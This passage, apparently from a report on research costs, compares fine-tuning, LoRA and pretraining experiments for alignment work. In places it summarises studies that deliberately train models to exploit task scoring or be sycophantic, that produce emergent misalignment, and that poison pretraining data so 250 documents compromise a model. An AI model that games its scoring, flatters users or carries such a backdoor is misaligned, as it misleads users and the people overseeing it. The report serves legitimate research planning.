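In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) study a related question with models that turn text into images. The team, from the company Black Forest Labs and several German research institutions, used eight H100s to train 1.2-billion-parameter models on up to 8 million pictures. They varied the share of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones, from zero to 9.6 per cent. Each model then generated 10,000 images, mostly from prompts meant to provoke unsafe output.

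| Unsafe pictures in the training data | Unsafe pictures in the output |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With 96,000 unsafe pictures in the training set, 20.6 per cent of the output was unsafe when the set held 8 million pictures, and 26.2 per cent when it held 1 million. With harmless prompts, every model produced only about 1 per cent unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues repeated three conditions with a second seed, and the results agreed to within 0.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of 4 points or more.

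Even a model trained on no unsafe pictures produced them for 16.6 per cent of prompts, much as Li and colleagues' filtered models produced harmful answers from harmless facts. Some of this came from the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. It is pretrained separately and does not change while the generator trains. When the team replaced it with SafeCLIP, an encoder with safety training, the unsafe share fell to 9.6 per cent. Safety learned in the encoder therefore seems to carry over partly to images, but SafeCLIP is also a different kind of encoder, so its safety training may not account for the whole drop. Because the encoder stayed fixed, the experiment cannot show what happens when a model learns text and images together.

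A university group could test that at a modest size by training four kinds of model: with or without safety verdicts in the text, and with images from the start or only near the end. The group would give each model the same harmful requests as text and as pictures. If joint training helps safety carry over, the verdicts should reduce compliance with pictured requests more in the models trained on images from the start. With 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion text tokens and 30 billion multimodal tokens, each run would take about 39 H100-days. Three seeds of each kind would take about 470 H100-days, or two months on one machine with eight H100s, and cost about $31,000 to rent.

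The main difficulty would be the models' limited ability to read images. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, models of this size did poorly on charts and printed text, and if a model cannot read a request in a picture, its failure to comply will look like a refusal. The group would first have to check that each model can read harmless requests in the same form.

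## What fine-tuning an existing checkpoint costs, and what it cannot show

Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about three H100-hours, which cost $8 at the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour. The formula is the same as for pretraining:

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times 10^8 = 4.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOPs}$$

An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs an hour. A compute-optimal pretraining run takes 1,400 times as long as fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens, because it uses 1,400 times as many tokens. Many alignment experiments use only a few thousand examples, which is far less than 100 million tokens. Most university groups can therefore afford to fine-tune and to repeat every run with several seeds, though it is less clear what these runs can show.

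### Full fine-tuning, adapters and frozen models

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it needs the same 16 bytes of memory per parameter as pretraining, or 112 GB for a 7B model, not counting activations.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. In place of a matrix *W*, the layer uses

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where *B* has as many rows as *W* but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and as many columns as *W*. The number *r* is the rank, often between 8 and 128, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Training changes only *A* and *B*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-32 correction has 262,144.

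Rank-32 adapters on all the layers of a typical 7B model have about 80 million parameters, which take 1.3 GB at 16 bytes each. The model's frozen weights take only 14 GB because they need no gradients, running averages or master copy. The total of about 15 GB leaves some room for activations on a 24 GB gaming card.

LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. The forward pass still uses every weight, and the backward pass still goes through every layer to reach the adapters. LoRA skips only the gradients of the frozen weights, so training takes about 4 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of 6.

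The third method trains a small head on a frozen model. The model processes each example once, and the head learns to turn the stored activations from one layer into a score. This takes little more memory than running the model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts that requirement at 14 to 16 GB for a 7B model.

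| Method | Values trained in a 7B model | Memory before activations | H100-hours for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7 billion | 112 GB | 3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | About 80 million | 15 GB | 2 |
| Linear head on a frozen model | About 4,000 | 14 GB | 1 |

### What recent multimodal studies used

Reinforcement learning takes much more compute than the table suggests, because the model has to write the answers that the program then scores. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to make vision-language models pay closer attention to details in images. Besides ordinary questions, the training included tasks in which the model was given a question, its answer and two nearly identical images, and had to pick the image that fitted the answer. On a machine with four H200s, one run took about 60 hours for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72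 hours for Qwen3-VL-8B, or 240 and 288 H200-hours. Each run involved roughly a million answers.

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised the average score on 12 image benchmarks by 2.0 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Each result comes from one run, though the method did better on every benchmark with both models. For the 7B model, running three seeds in each of two arms would take 15 days on the same machine and cost about $3,900 at the H100 price, or somewhat more on H200s.

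Training a linear head on a frozen model can take almost no time. Developers usually make reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning a whole model on human preferences. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a linear head on frozen Qwen3-VL models to score a real caption above a copy with an error, such as a blue fence where the picture shows a red one. With the activations of the 2-billion-parameter model already stored, they could train heads with 540 different settings in about nine GPU-minutes. A head on the 32-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench, a test of judging answers about images.

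Training a head on a model's stored activations is reported to take about a thousandth of the compute of full fine-tuning, but this leaves out the forward passes that both methods need. A forward pass is about a third of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, so the first head reduces compute only by a factor of about three. Later heads that reuse the same activations need very little additional compute. A good benchmark score is also weak evidence of what a head has learned. Two heads trained on different subsets of the altered captions had similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations (descriptions of things not in the picture).

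Interpretability needs no training of the model at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether multimodal models use something they learned from images when they solve problems in text. They measured the average difference between a model's internal values for text and for images, which gives a direction *v*, and removed that direction from each internal state *h* as the model worked:

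$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha (h \cdot v)\, v$$

Setting α to 1 removes the direction completely. Chameleon-7B's accuracy fell by 27.6 points on written navigation puzzles and rose by 5.6 points on logical expressions. The whole study covered ten models from six families and took about 150 GPU-hours. The largest experiment, a control that removed 60 random directions from Chameleon-7B, used about 50 of them.

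Using another group's checkpoint does not weaken the conclusions of work like this, or of evaluations, because both study the finished model. Preference training and reinforcement learning always start from an existing model, at companies as well as universities.

### Models with a deliberate flaw

Researchers also fine-tune models to give them a known flaw, then study how it spreads and whether they can detect or repair it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes several such models, all made with LoRA. Training on about 1,000 examples produced models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored, and about 20 examples were enough to produce sycophantic ones. The researchers trained each model of 7 to 20 billion parameters with five seeds, but had enough compute for only one seed at 70 billion. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), making one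 misaligned model took 20 to 75 minutes on a single H100 or H200, which would cost $1 to $3.50.

This kind of work has produced a particularly useful result, which is that narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in general. Researchers first saw this effect, called emergent misalignment, in language models trained to write insecure code. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports it in a multimodal model, Gemma3-4B, which was trained using LoRA on 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a question and a racist answer. An H100 can do the arithmetic for that many examples in a few minutes at most.

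They then tested the model on 250 everyday photographs with unrelated questions, and on 150 text-only prompts. Another model rated the answers for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the worst of three answers counted. The original model scored 1.4 on the photographs. After training with a rank-128 adapter, the model scored 70.7 on the photographs and 41.2 on text. With a rank-8 adapter, it scored 39.1 on the photographs but only 1.2 on text, so a developer who tested that model only with text would have missed the misalignment.

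The gap between the image and text results is less certain than the misalignment itself, because the two tests used different questions and the photographs were closer in form to the training examples. The paper also reports 39.12, with the same margin of error, for both the rank-8 adapter and a rank-128 adapter trained on data that was only 10 per cent harmful, so one of these figures may be a copying error. But a rise from 1.4 to about 70 is far too large for these problems to explain. Further fine-tuning on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it.

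### When the cheaper method gives a different answer

A group that uses LoRA because it cannot afford full fine-tuning may get a different result. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, using the same 6,000 examples of insecure code. Full fine-tuning of a model this size needs more than 500 GB of memory, and the study used eight H100s for it. LoRA ran on one GB10, the chip in an Nvidia desktop computer. Across four seeds, the LoRA models gave coherent but misaligned answers to 3.4 per cent of general questions, compared with 0.3 per cent for the fully fine-tuned models.

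Their explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the narrow habit well, so training instead strengthens a general "bad character" that the model can already produce. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the habit alone. But the learning rates also differed between the two methods, and within LoRA the effect depended on both rank and learning rate, so capacity may not fully explain the difference.

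Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent the problem either. When the training data was openly harmful medical advice, about a fifth of the fully fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. The racist answers Gulati and Raval used are openly harmful too, which may be why higher ranks made their model worse instead of better.

In other experiments, adapters work about as well as full fine-tuning. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a safety training method was applied to two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, attack success and accuracy with rank-128 adapters were within about 0.6 percentage points of the results with full fine-tuning.

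A group can check an important LoRA result by fully fine-tuning a smaller model, since three H100-hours are enough to fully fine-tune a 7B model on 100 million tokens. LoRA may also be the right method for studying what happens when customers adapt a company's model, because it is cheaper than full fine-tuning and customers are more likely to use it.

### Training data that outsiders have not seen

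Most open-weight models are released without their pretraining data, which makes it difficult to tell where a behaviour came from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether multimodal training had created the image-related direction or only strengthened it. They removed the direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from Qwen2.5-7B, the matching language model, and accuracy fell by 18.5 points more on spatial tasks than on the controls. Because the documentation for Qwen2.5-7B describes text-only pretraining, they could conclude that the direction was already present and that images had strengthened it. The composition of Qwen3's pretraining data is not fully public, so a similar result there could mean either that text alone produced the direction or that the "text" model had already learned from images.

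The evidence that training created the direction in Chameleon is weaker than it appears. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B had almost no effect, but Chameleon's developers trained it from scratch rather than from LLaMA-7B, which only has a similar design. Two networks trained separately arrange their internal values differently, so a direction from one would probably mean little in the other, regardless of their training data. A convincing test would require another pretraining run to produce a version of Chameleon trained only on text.

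Fully open models such as Olmo 3 solve part of the problem, because researchers can search the training corpus for the material they suspect. They can find out what the model trained on, but not how it would have turned out without that material. Many questions can be answered without knowing either. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a model misreads X-rays when the user suggests a wrong diagnosis can test for this without knowing the cause.

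### Dispositions that were already there

Twenty examples are too few to teach a model what flattery is. If fine-tuning on them makes the model sycophantic, they must mostly be bringing out something it learned earlier. There is direct evidence that this happens in emergent misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in the internal values of a misaligned model and added it to another model that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8 per cent of the time, against about 1.1 per cent when they added random directions. In a model trained on openly harmful examples, removing the direction cut misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent. The direction therefore contributes to misaligned answers and probably dates from pretraining, but it accounts for only part of the behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026)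 reports that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

This limits what a fine-tuning study can show about data. Gulati and Raval found that fine-tuning Gemma3-4B on 1,500 racist answers can make it behave badly in general. Their experiment doesn't show whether similar text in a pretraining corpus would do the same, because the model they started from had already learned from the web how bigots talk.

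The usual argument for studying fine-tuned checkpoints is that deployed systems are fine-tuned checkpoints too. They carry the same kinds of dispositions from pretraining, and a company that adapts a model needs to know which ones its data will bring out. This is a good argument if the concern is the safety of deployed models, and it makes predicting those effects from activations valuable. But fine-tuning an existing checkpoint does not show how the dispositions got there.

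### Safety training that comes off

A model that looks safe after fine-tuning may not stay safe. Maini and colleagues found that training their ordinary model on school mathematics undid part of its safety training. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *Beyond Safe Data*. The three models they compared, including one from Maini and colleagues, all complied with almost no direct harmful requests. The models differed only when an attacker manipulated the prompt, supplied the first words of the answer, or fine-tuned the model further. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training applied only after pretraining changes a model's behavior but leaves most of its underlying capabilities intact.

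A study that fine-tunes a model for safety and tests it immediately will tend to overstate the benefit. Researchers can correct for this by fine-tuning the model again, on harmless data and on harmful data, before the final test. Each of these runs takes a few H100-hours or less on a 7B model, so there is little reason to omit them.

Deployed models also get much of their safety from post-training, so this fragility is a problem for real systems as well as a weakness of the method. Fine-tuning can also help prevent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples asking for the bad behaviour, so that the examples affect the model's general character less. It cut misaligned answers after training on insecure code from 4.75 per cent to none. But when they steered a model away from the misaligned direction during training on bad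 medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent.

Deliberately flawed models can lead to the opposite error. If good behaviour added by fine-tuning is easy to remove, bad behaviour added the same way may be too. A repair that works on such a model might therefore fail on a flaw that formed gradually over trillions of tokens. The flaw Gulati and Raval introduced, however, survived both of the repairs they tried.

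### Heavily overtrained checkpoints

Overtraining may make checkpoints harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after tuning, the final checkpoint did about 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, and about 2 per cent worse on science questions.

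They also turned the checkpoints into multimodal models using the LLaVA recipe. Longer pretraining kept improving scores on image tasks, but the models lost more of what they had learned from text. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, this loss was larger than the gain from the extra pretraining.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation that helps to explain this. If fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

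$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2\, \kappa$$

where κ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in the direction of the change. Forgetting thus depends on how far the weights move and how sensitive the model is to that movement. Springer and colleagues measured sensitivity by adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights of very small models, and the damage grew with the length of pretraining.

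In an alignment experiment, such damage could be mistaken for an effect of the data. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning may have learned something bad from the new examples, or it may have lost some of its earlier training. That loss can be severe. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a coding agent on short multiple-choice examples before reinforcement learning reduced its success on software problems from 28 to 6.4 per cent, although it learned the multiple-choice task well. Comparing the model with a second one, fine-tuned on unrelated harmless data in the same format, helps to separate the two explanations.

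The effect may not reach most 7B checkpoints. Springer and colleagues did not find it in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. It appeared in the 1-billion-parameter model after 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. Olmo 3 7B and the typical dense model of its class were trained on less than half as many tokens per parameter. If the effect depends on that ratio, these models are still some way below the level where it appeared, but this needs testing before anyone relies on it.

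The effects of fine-tuning also depend on its settings. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and found that, at the same training loss, lower rates preserved more of the models' general abilities. They attribute this sensitivity to the reduction of the learning rate during pretraining, which lets a model settle where the loss curves more sharply. According to *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026), moving gradually from pretraining data to the new data also helps, as does continuing to mix in some pretraining examples. Both are easiest with a model whose pretraining corpus is public.

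Watts and colleagues made the checkpoint itself less sensitive. They gave OLMo-2-1B a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens with an optimiser designed to find flatter regions of the loss, and the model then forgot 31 per cent less when they fine-tuned it on mathematics. This optimiser roughly doubles the compute, so the stage would take about 120 H100-days for a 7B model. A developer could justify that for a model many people will fine-tune, but a group running one experiment would do better to try a lower learning rate first.

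### The same question studied both ways

Suppose a group wants to know whether training on captioned photographs from a gossip forum makes a multimodal model more likely to judge people's character by their looks. It could fine-tune one copy of an open 7B base model on 100 million tokens from the forum, and another on 100 million tokens of similar photographs with neutral captions. Or it could pretrain two models from scratch, one on a corpus that is 1 per cent forum data and one on the same corpus with the forum data replaced by the neutral material.

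The table assumes three seeds per arm. Each model gets the same 100 million tokens of instruction tuning before the test. The pretraining runs use 140 billion tokens of text or the equivalent, plus enough compute for images at the highest ratio Wu and colleagues tested.

| | Fine-tuning | Pretraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 35 H100-hours | 1,210 H100-days |
| Rental cost at $2.74 an hour | $97 | $79,000 |
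| Time on eight H100s | Under 5 hours | 5 months |
| Main confounds | The forum comes late and undiluted; the checkpoint may already have trained on it | The replacement may differ in other ways; a lightly trained model may read images poorly |
| Conclusion if the forum models judge people more | Further training on the forum makes this checkpoint judge people by their looks more than neutral material does | At 1 per cent of the corpus, the forum makes a model of this size and training length do so, even after instruction tuning |

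In the pretraining runs, the model would see about 1.6 billion tokens from the forum, sixteen times as many as in the fine-tuning runs, but mixed in with all its other training data. Neither experiment would show that a particular company's model judges people because of this forum, since that would also depend on the company's data, the size of its model and its post-training.

If fine-tuning on the forum has no effect, the result is hard to interpret. The forum may be harmless, or the checkpoint's own pretraining may have already had whatever effect the forum could have. Using a model with a public corpus would let the group check how much of the forum was in its pretraining data. Finding no effect from pretraining on the forum would be more informative, though three seeds per arm could still miss a small effect.

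Fine-tuning could also give the wrong impression of how long an effect lasts. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that 135-million-parameter models retained post-training data better through later fine-tuning if some of that data had been mixed into pretraining. A habit from the forum might likewise be harder to remove if the model had learned it during pretraining. The group could fine-tune all its models once more on harmless conversations and repeat the test, which would add only about 18 H100-hours to either experiment.

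Fine-tuning would cost the group $97 and pretraining $79,000, so it should fine-tune first. A clear effect would show that the forum can change a model's behaviour and would give the group a tested set of questions to use on pretrained models. The group would then have to decide whether to use its machine for five months to learn what the forum does when it makes up 1 per cent of a corpus.

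## Cheaper ways to study pretraining itself

Several study designs cost more than a $97 fine-tuning study and much less than a $79,000 pretraining experiment. A group can train smaller models from scratch, continue training from somebody else's checkpoint, or share the large runs with a company or a government institute. The first two save compute by leaving out some feature of the full-size run, which researchers must assume does not affect the answer.

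### Smaller models trained from scratch

If the number of training tokens stays in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. At 20 tokens per parameter,

$$C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

so a model with a tenth of the parameters takes a hundredth of the compute. The table assumes 40 per cent utilisation and the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour.

| Parameters | Tokens | H100-days per run | Cost of two arms with three seeds each |
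|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 7 billion | 0.43 | $170 |
| 700 million | 14 billion | 1.7 | $680 |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 6.9 | $2,700 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 172 | $68,000 |

The real saving is somewhat smaller, because small models use less of a chip's capacity. The A100-hours that Elgaar and Amiri report imply about 28 per cent utilisation for a 1-billion-parameter model and 21 per cent for a 70-million-parameter model.

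Training all three of the smaller sizes would cost about $3,600 and take a week on eight H100s. The group could then see whether the difference between the arms grows, shrinks or stays the same as the models get larger. To draw conclusions about a 7-billion-parameter model, it would have to assume that the trend continues over another fivefold increase in size.

### When small models predict larger ones

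The simplest way to extrapolate is to assume that the arm that does better at a small size will also do better at a large one. A more elaborate way is to train models of several sizes in each arm, fit the curve $L(C) = A/C^{\alpha} + E$ to their losses, and use it to predict the loss at the target compute. A second, S-shaped curve then converts the predicted loss into a predicted accuracy.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on the choice of a pretraining corpus. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, using 100 tokens per parameter and three seeds. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave better scores at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters. With 150 million parameters, this was true for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.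 Models of that size took around 2 per cent of the compute used for the 1-billion-parameter models. None of the eight versions of curve fitting gave better decisions for the same compute.

Many of the wrong predictions probably involve corpora of similar quality, since scores at 1 billion parameters varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The success rate also depended heavily on the test. Small models needed very little compute to predict results on some science questions, but they were almost no help on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Magnusson and colleagues included no alignment tests, so the 80 per cent success rate may not hold for those.

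Small models often answer at chance level, which hides any difference between the arms of an experiment. Magnusson and colleagues found that it helps to measure the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. On MMLU and four other benchmarks, they could then predict more than 80 per cent of the winners with a ten-thousandth of the compute. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar measure on 30-million-parameter models to help choose the data mixture for Olmo 3. Each of these models would take less than half an H100-hour to train. An alignment researcher could likewise measure the probability a small model gives to the aligned option in a scenario, even if its choices look random.

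The choice of learning rate can make comparisons between small models unreliable. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 versions of pretraining data using 125-million-parameter models, all trained at the same learning rate. This ranking differed greatly from the one they got with 1-billion-parameter models, whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. Even among the small models, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of a popular web corpus and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

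Their explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where *g* is the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the held-out text, and *H* describes how sharply the held-out loss curves. The first term is large when the training data moves the weights in a useful direction. The second depends on the curvature, and it grows with the square of the learning rate, so it can change which dataset looks better. When Wang and colleagues trained the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95. This works for ranking datasets by loss. But a model trained so gently learns little, so the method is unlikely to help with behaviour that requires a reasonably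 capable model.

The two studies are compatible. Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every corpus, even at the larger size, so they tested only whether a ranking holds when size changes. Wang and colleagues also tested whether it holds when the settings are retuned, as they would be if a developer adopted the result.

Some effects appear only in models of certain sizes. Elgaar and Amiri found that sorting the training text by linguistic measures, such as how early in life people learn its words, made training more stable in their smallest models, but the difference was smaller at 410 million parameters. *Pythia* reports that in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on a task came to depend on how often the relevant terms appeared in the pretraining data, but only after about 45 per cent of training. The effect was largely absent from smaller models, so a group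 that stopped at 1.4 billion parameters would probably have missed it.

Researchers also have to decide what to hold constant as the model grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that contained a few deliberately harmful documents. The attack's success depended on the number of these documents, and their share of the corpus made little difference. At every size, 250 documents were enough to compromise the model, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, and extrapolating from the smallest model that way would have given about 5,400 documents for the largest. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the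 effect survives realistic safety training.

Researchers studying the effect of stories about AI at small scale would face the same choice. If the stories make up 1 per cent of a small model's corpus, the researchers have to decide whether to give a larger model the same percentage or the same number of stories. They can only find out which comparison is right by training models of several sizes.

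### Continued pretraining and its diminishing returns

Training an existing 7-billion-parameter checkpoint on 10 billion new tokens takes about 12 H100-days, compared with 172 for a compute-optimal run from scratch. The resulting model is also much more capable, because the checkpoint was already trained on trillions of tokens. Using this method to study pretraining means assuming that a model responds to new data late in training much as it would have earlier.

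Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that the response weakens. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on general web text, then continued on code or mathematics. Across more than 450 runs, which also included models enlarged partway through, the final loss followed the formula

$$L = A\, D_1^{-\alpha_1}\, D_2^{-(\alpha_2 - \alpha_3 \log D_1)} + E$$

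where $D_1$ is the number of tokens in the first stage and $D_2$ the number in the second. A model with more pretraining starts the second stage at a lower loss. But the exponent on $D_2$, which sets how quickly the loss falls with new data, drops by the same amount each time $D_1$ grows tenfold. Suppose the exponent falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Doubling the new data would then remove 3.4 per cent of the avoidable loss (the part above *E*) instead of 6.7 per cent.

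Liew and Kato saw stronger saturation when they doubled a model's size by stacking a second copy of its layers on top of the first. The enlarged model did better than a model of the same size trained from scratch when given few additional tokens, but the model trained from scratch overtook it with more tokens.

The formula also implies that a model with less pretraining should eventually overtake one with more, if both get enough new data. Liew and Kato could not confirm this because random variation between runs was too large. In practice, a heavily trained checkpoint is still a good starting point for reaching a low loss. The formula comes from models of at most 1 billion parameters and from losses on ordinary text, code and mathematics, so applying it to alignment behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model is speculative.

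How much training a model has already had matters most when an alignment experiment finds no effect. If continued pretraining on stories about treacherous AI barely changes Olmo 3 7B, the stories may be harmless, or the model may have had too much training to respond to them. Repeating the experiment from a much earlier checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

### Whether late safety data can replace early data

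The evidence on timing is mixed. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of documents about well-behaved AI by adding them in the last tenth of training, which would take about 75 of the 830 H100-days in a full run. But in Korbak and colleagues' experiment on personal information, starting earlier worked better.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the safety material was introduced while keeping the sources of data the same. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten passages, refusals and warning markers from Maini and colleagues' work. One model got this material from the start. Two others trained only on text rated safe for the first 20 and 60 per cent of training respectively, and then got the material too. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

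When the models generated text in the ordinary way, starting at 20 per cent was among the best choices straight after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. But when the models used the search procedure that avoids the warning marker, starting at the beginning worked best. An early start also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests, and made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart using the models' internal activations.

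Adding safety data late can therefore produce similar behaviour in ordinary use, but a group studying how a model represents harm internally should not rely on it. The experiment is confounded because models that started on safety data later also saw less of it in total. The error bars seem to reflect repeated text generation from the same models, so they do not measure variation between pretraining runs.

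### Branching from shared checkpoints

To branch from a checkpoint, a group downloads the weights, the optimiser's running averages and the original data, and resumes training from that point. One branch continues on the original data as the control, while another trains on the altered data. Both branches share the same training up to the split, so the group needs compute only for the training after it.

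The Pythia family was designed for research on pretraining. It has two models at each of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on different versions of the same corpus. Every model has 154 checkpoints, and researchers can use a published tool to reconstruct the data used at each training step. In one of the original case studies, the developers repeated the last 7 per cent of training, and separately the last 21 per cent, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, repeating the last 7 per cent would take about 25 H100-days.

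Souly and colleagues also used Pythia to save compute. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and again found that the number of harmful documents mattered more than their share of the training data. This is some evidence that branching can produce the same result as pretraining from scratch, at least for a flaw that a model picks up from very little data.

Sometimes the models needed for a comparison have already been released. Pythia includes models trained on the same corpus with and without near-duplicate documents, so anyone can test how removing them affects a behaviour without training anything. *DataDecide* offers many more comparisons, including one between models trained on a standard corpus with and without its Reddit posts. A researcher who suspects that Reddit makes models more hostile could compare these at 1 billion parameters, with three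 seeds each. These models are weak by current standards, but the comparison would take only a few GPU-hours.

Olmo 3 allows similar work on a much stronger model. Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints from every major stage and invited others to branch from any of them. To judge a new dataset, they trained one branch of a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of the dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a branch trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. At the training speed they report, each branch of a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 15 H100-days. Running both branches with three seeds each would cost about $5,900 and take about 11 days on eight H100s. They also combined promising datasets in 100-billion-token runs and fine-tuned the resulting models to check that the gains lasted.

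A branch cannot change anything fixed before the split, including the architecture, the token vocabulary and what the model has already learned. Pythia, *DataDecide* and Olmo 3 are text-only, so a branch from one of them cannot include images from the start of training.

Branches from the same checkpoint also tend to resemble each other more than separate pretraining runs would. Running three seeds after the split shows how much the last part of training varies, but not whether a model with a different start would have responded the same way. A small spread between branches can therefore make a result look more general than it is.

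### Getting several models from one run

The learning-rate schedule determines how useful a checkpoint is for branching. Under the common cosine schedule, the learning rate falls smoothly to about a tenth of its peak by an end point the developer fixes in advance. Halfway through training, the rate is still high, so a checkpoint performs worse than a model whose schedule was set to end there, as the shorter runs did in Kaplan and colleagues' study.

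Ettinger and colleagues had this difficulty while monitoring Olmo 3. A developer can judge a 7-billion-parameter model by periodically starting a side branch and lowering its learning rate to zero. That took too much compute at 32 billion parameters, so they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart. A group that tests released checkpoints to find when a behaviour first appears should also account for the learning rate, or it may mistake an effect of the falling rate for something the model learned late.

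A warmup-stable-decay schedule avoids much of the problem. The learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run, and falls only in the last tenth or so. A group can save checkpoints during the constant phase and give each one its own short decay, which produces a finished model for every training length. For lengths $B_1 < B_2 < \ldots < B_k$, the number of tokens needed is

$$0.9\,B_k + 0.1\sum_{i=1}^{k} B_i$$

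Separate runs must each train from the start, so training 7-billion-parameter models on 35, 70 and 140 billion tokens would take about 301 H100-days, compared with 185 for one run with three learning-rate decays. Liew and Kato used this single-run schedule to keep their whole project to an estimated 3,000 GPU-hours. In a check at 100 million parameters, the schedule gave a slightly lower loss than the cosine schedule.

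The same arrangement suits experiments on data used late in training. If two arms differ only in the last tenth of training, a group can train the first nine tenths once and branch six runs from it, which takes 1.5 times the compute of one full run instead of 6 times. All six branches would then share the same first nine tenths. Training that part three times with different seeds, with two branches from each, would take 3.3 times the compute and give a much better idea of how far the result depends on it.

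### Working with companies and government institutes

Some experiments are too large for a university's budget even with these savings. Pretraining the 72 models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch would take about 7,400 H100-days by the 6*ND* estimate at 40 per cent utilisation, or roughly $485,000 at the October price. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute carried out the study, and some researchers also held posts at Oxford or ETH Zurich. Anthropic researchers led the large pretraining experiments. The Security Institute's Alexandra Souly did most of the less expensive work on existing checkpoints, and the team used public supercomputers in Birmingham and Bristol for part of the project.

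Such arrangements may limit a team's independence. A company that provides the compute can influence which questions the team studies, and it may not want an embarrassing answer published. Qin and colleagues describe commercial pressure against publication as a general problem. A government institute has no product to protect, but it may have security reasons to keep a result private.

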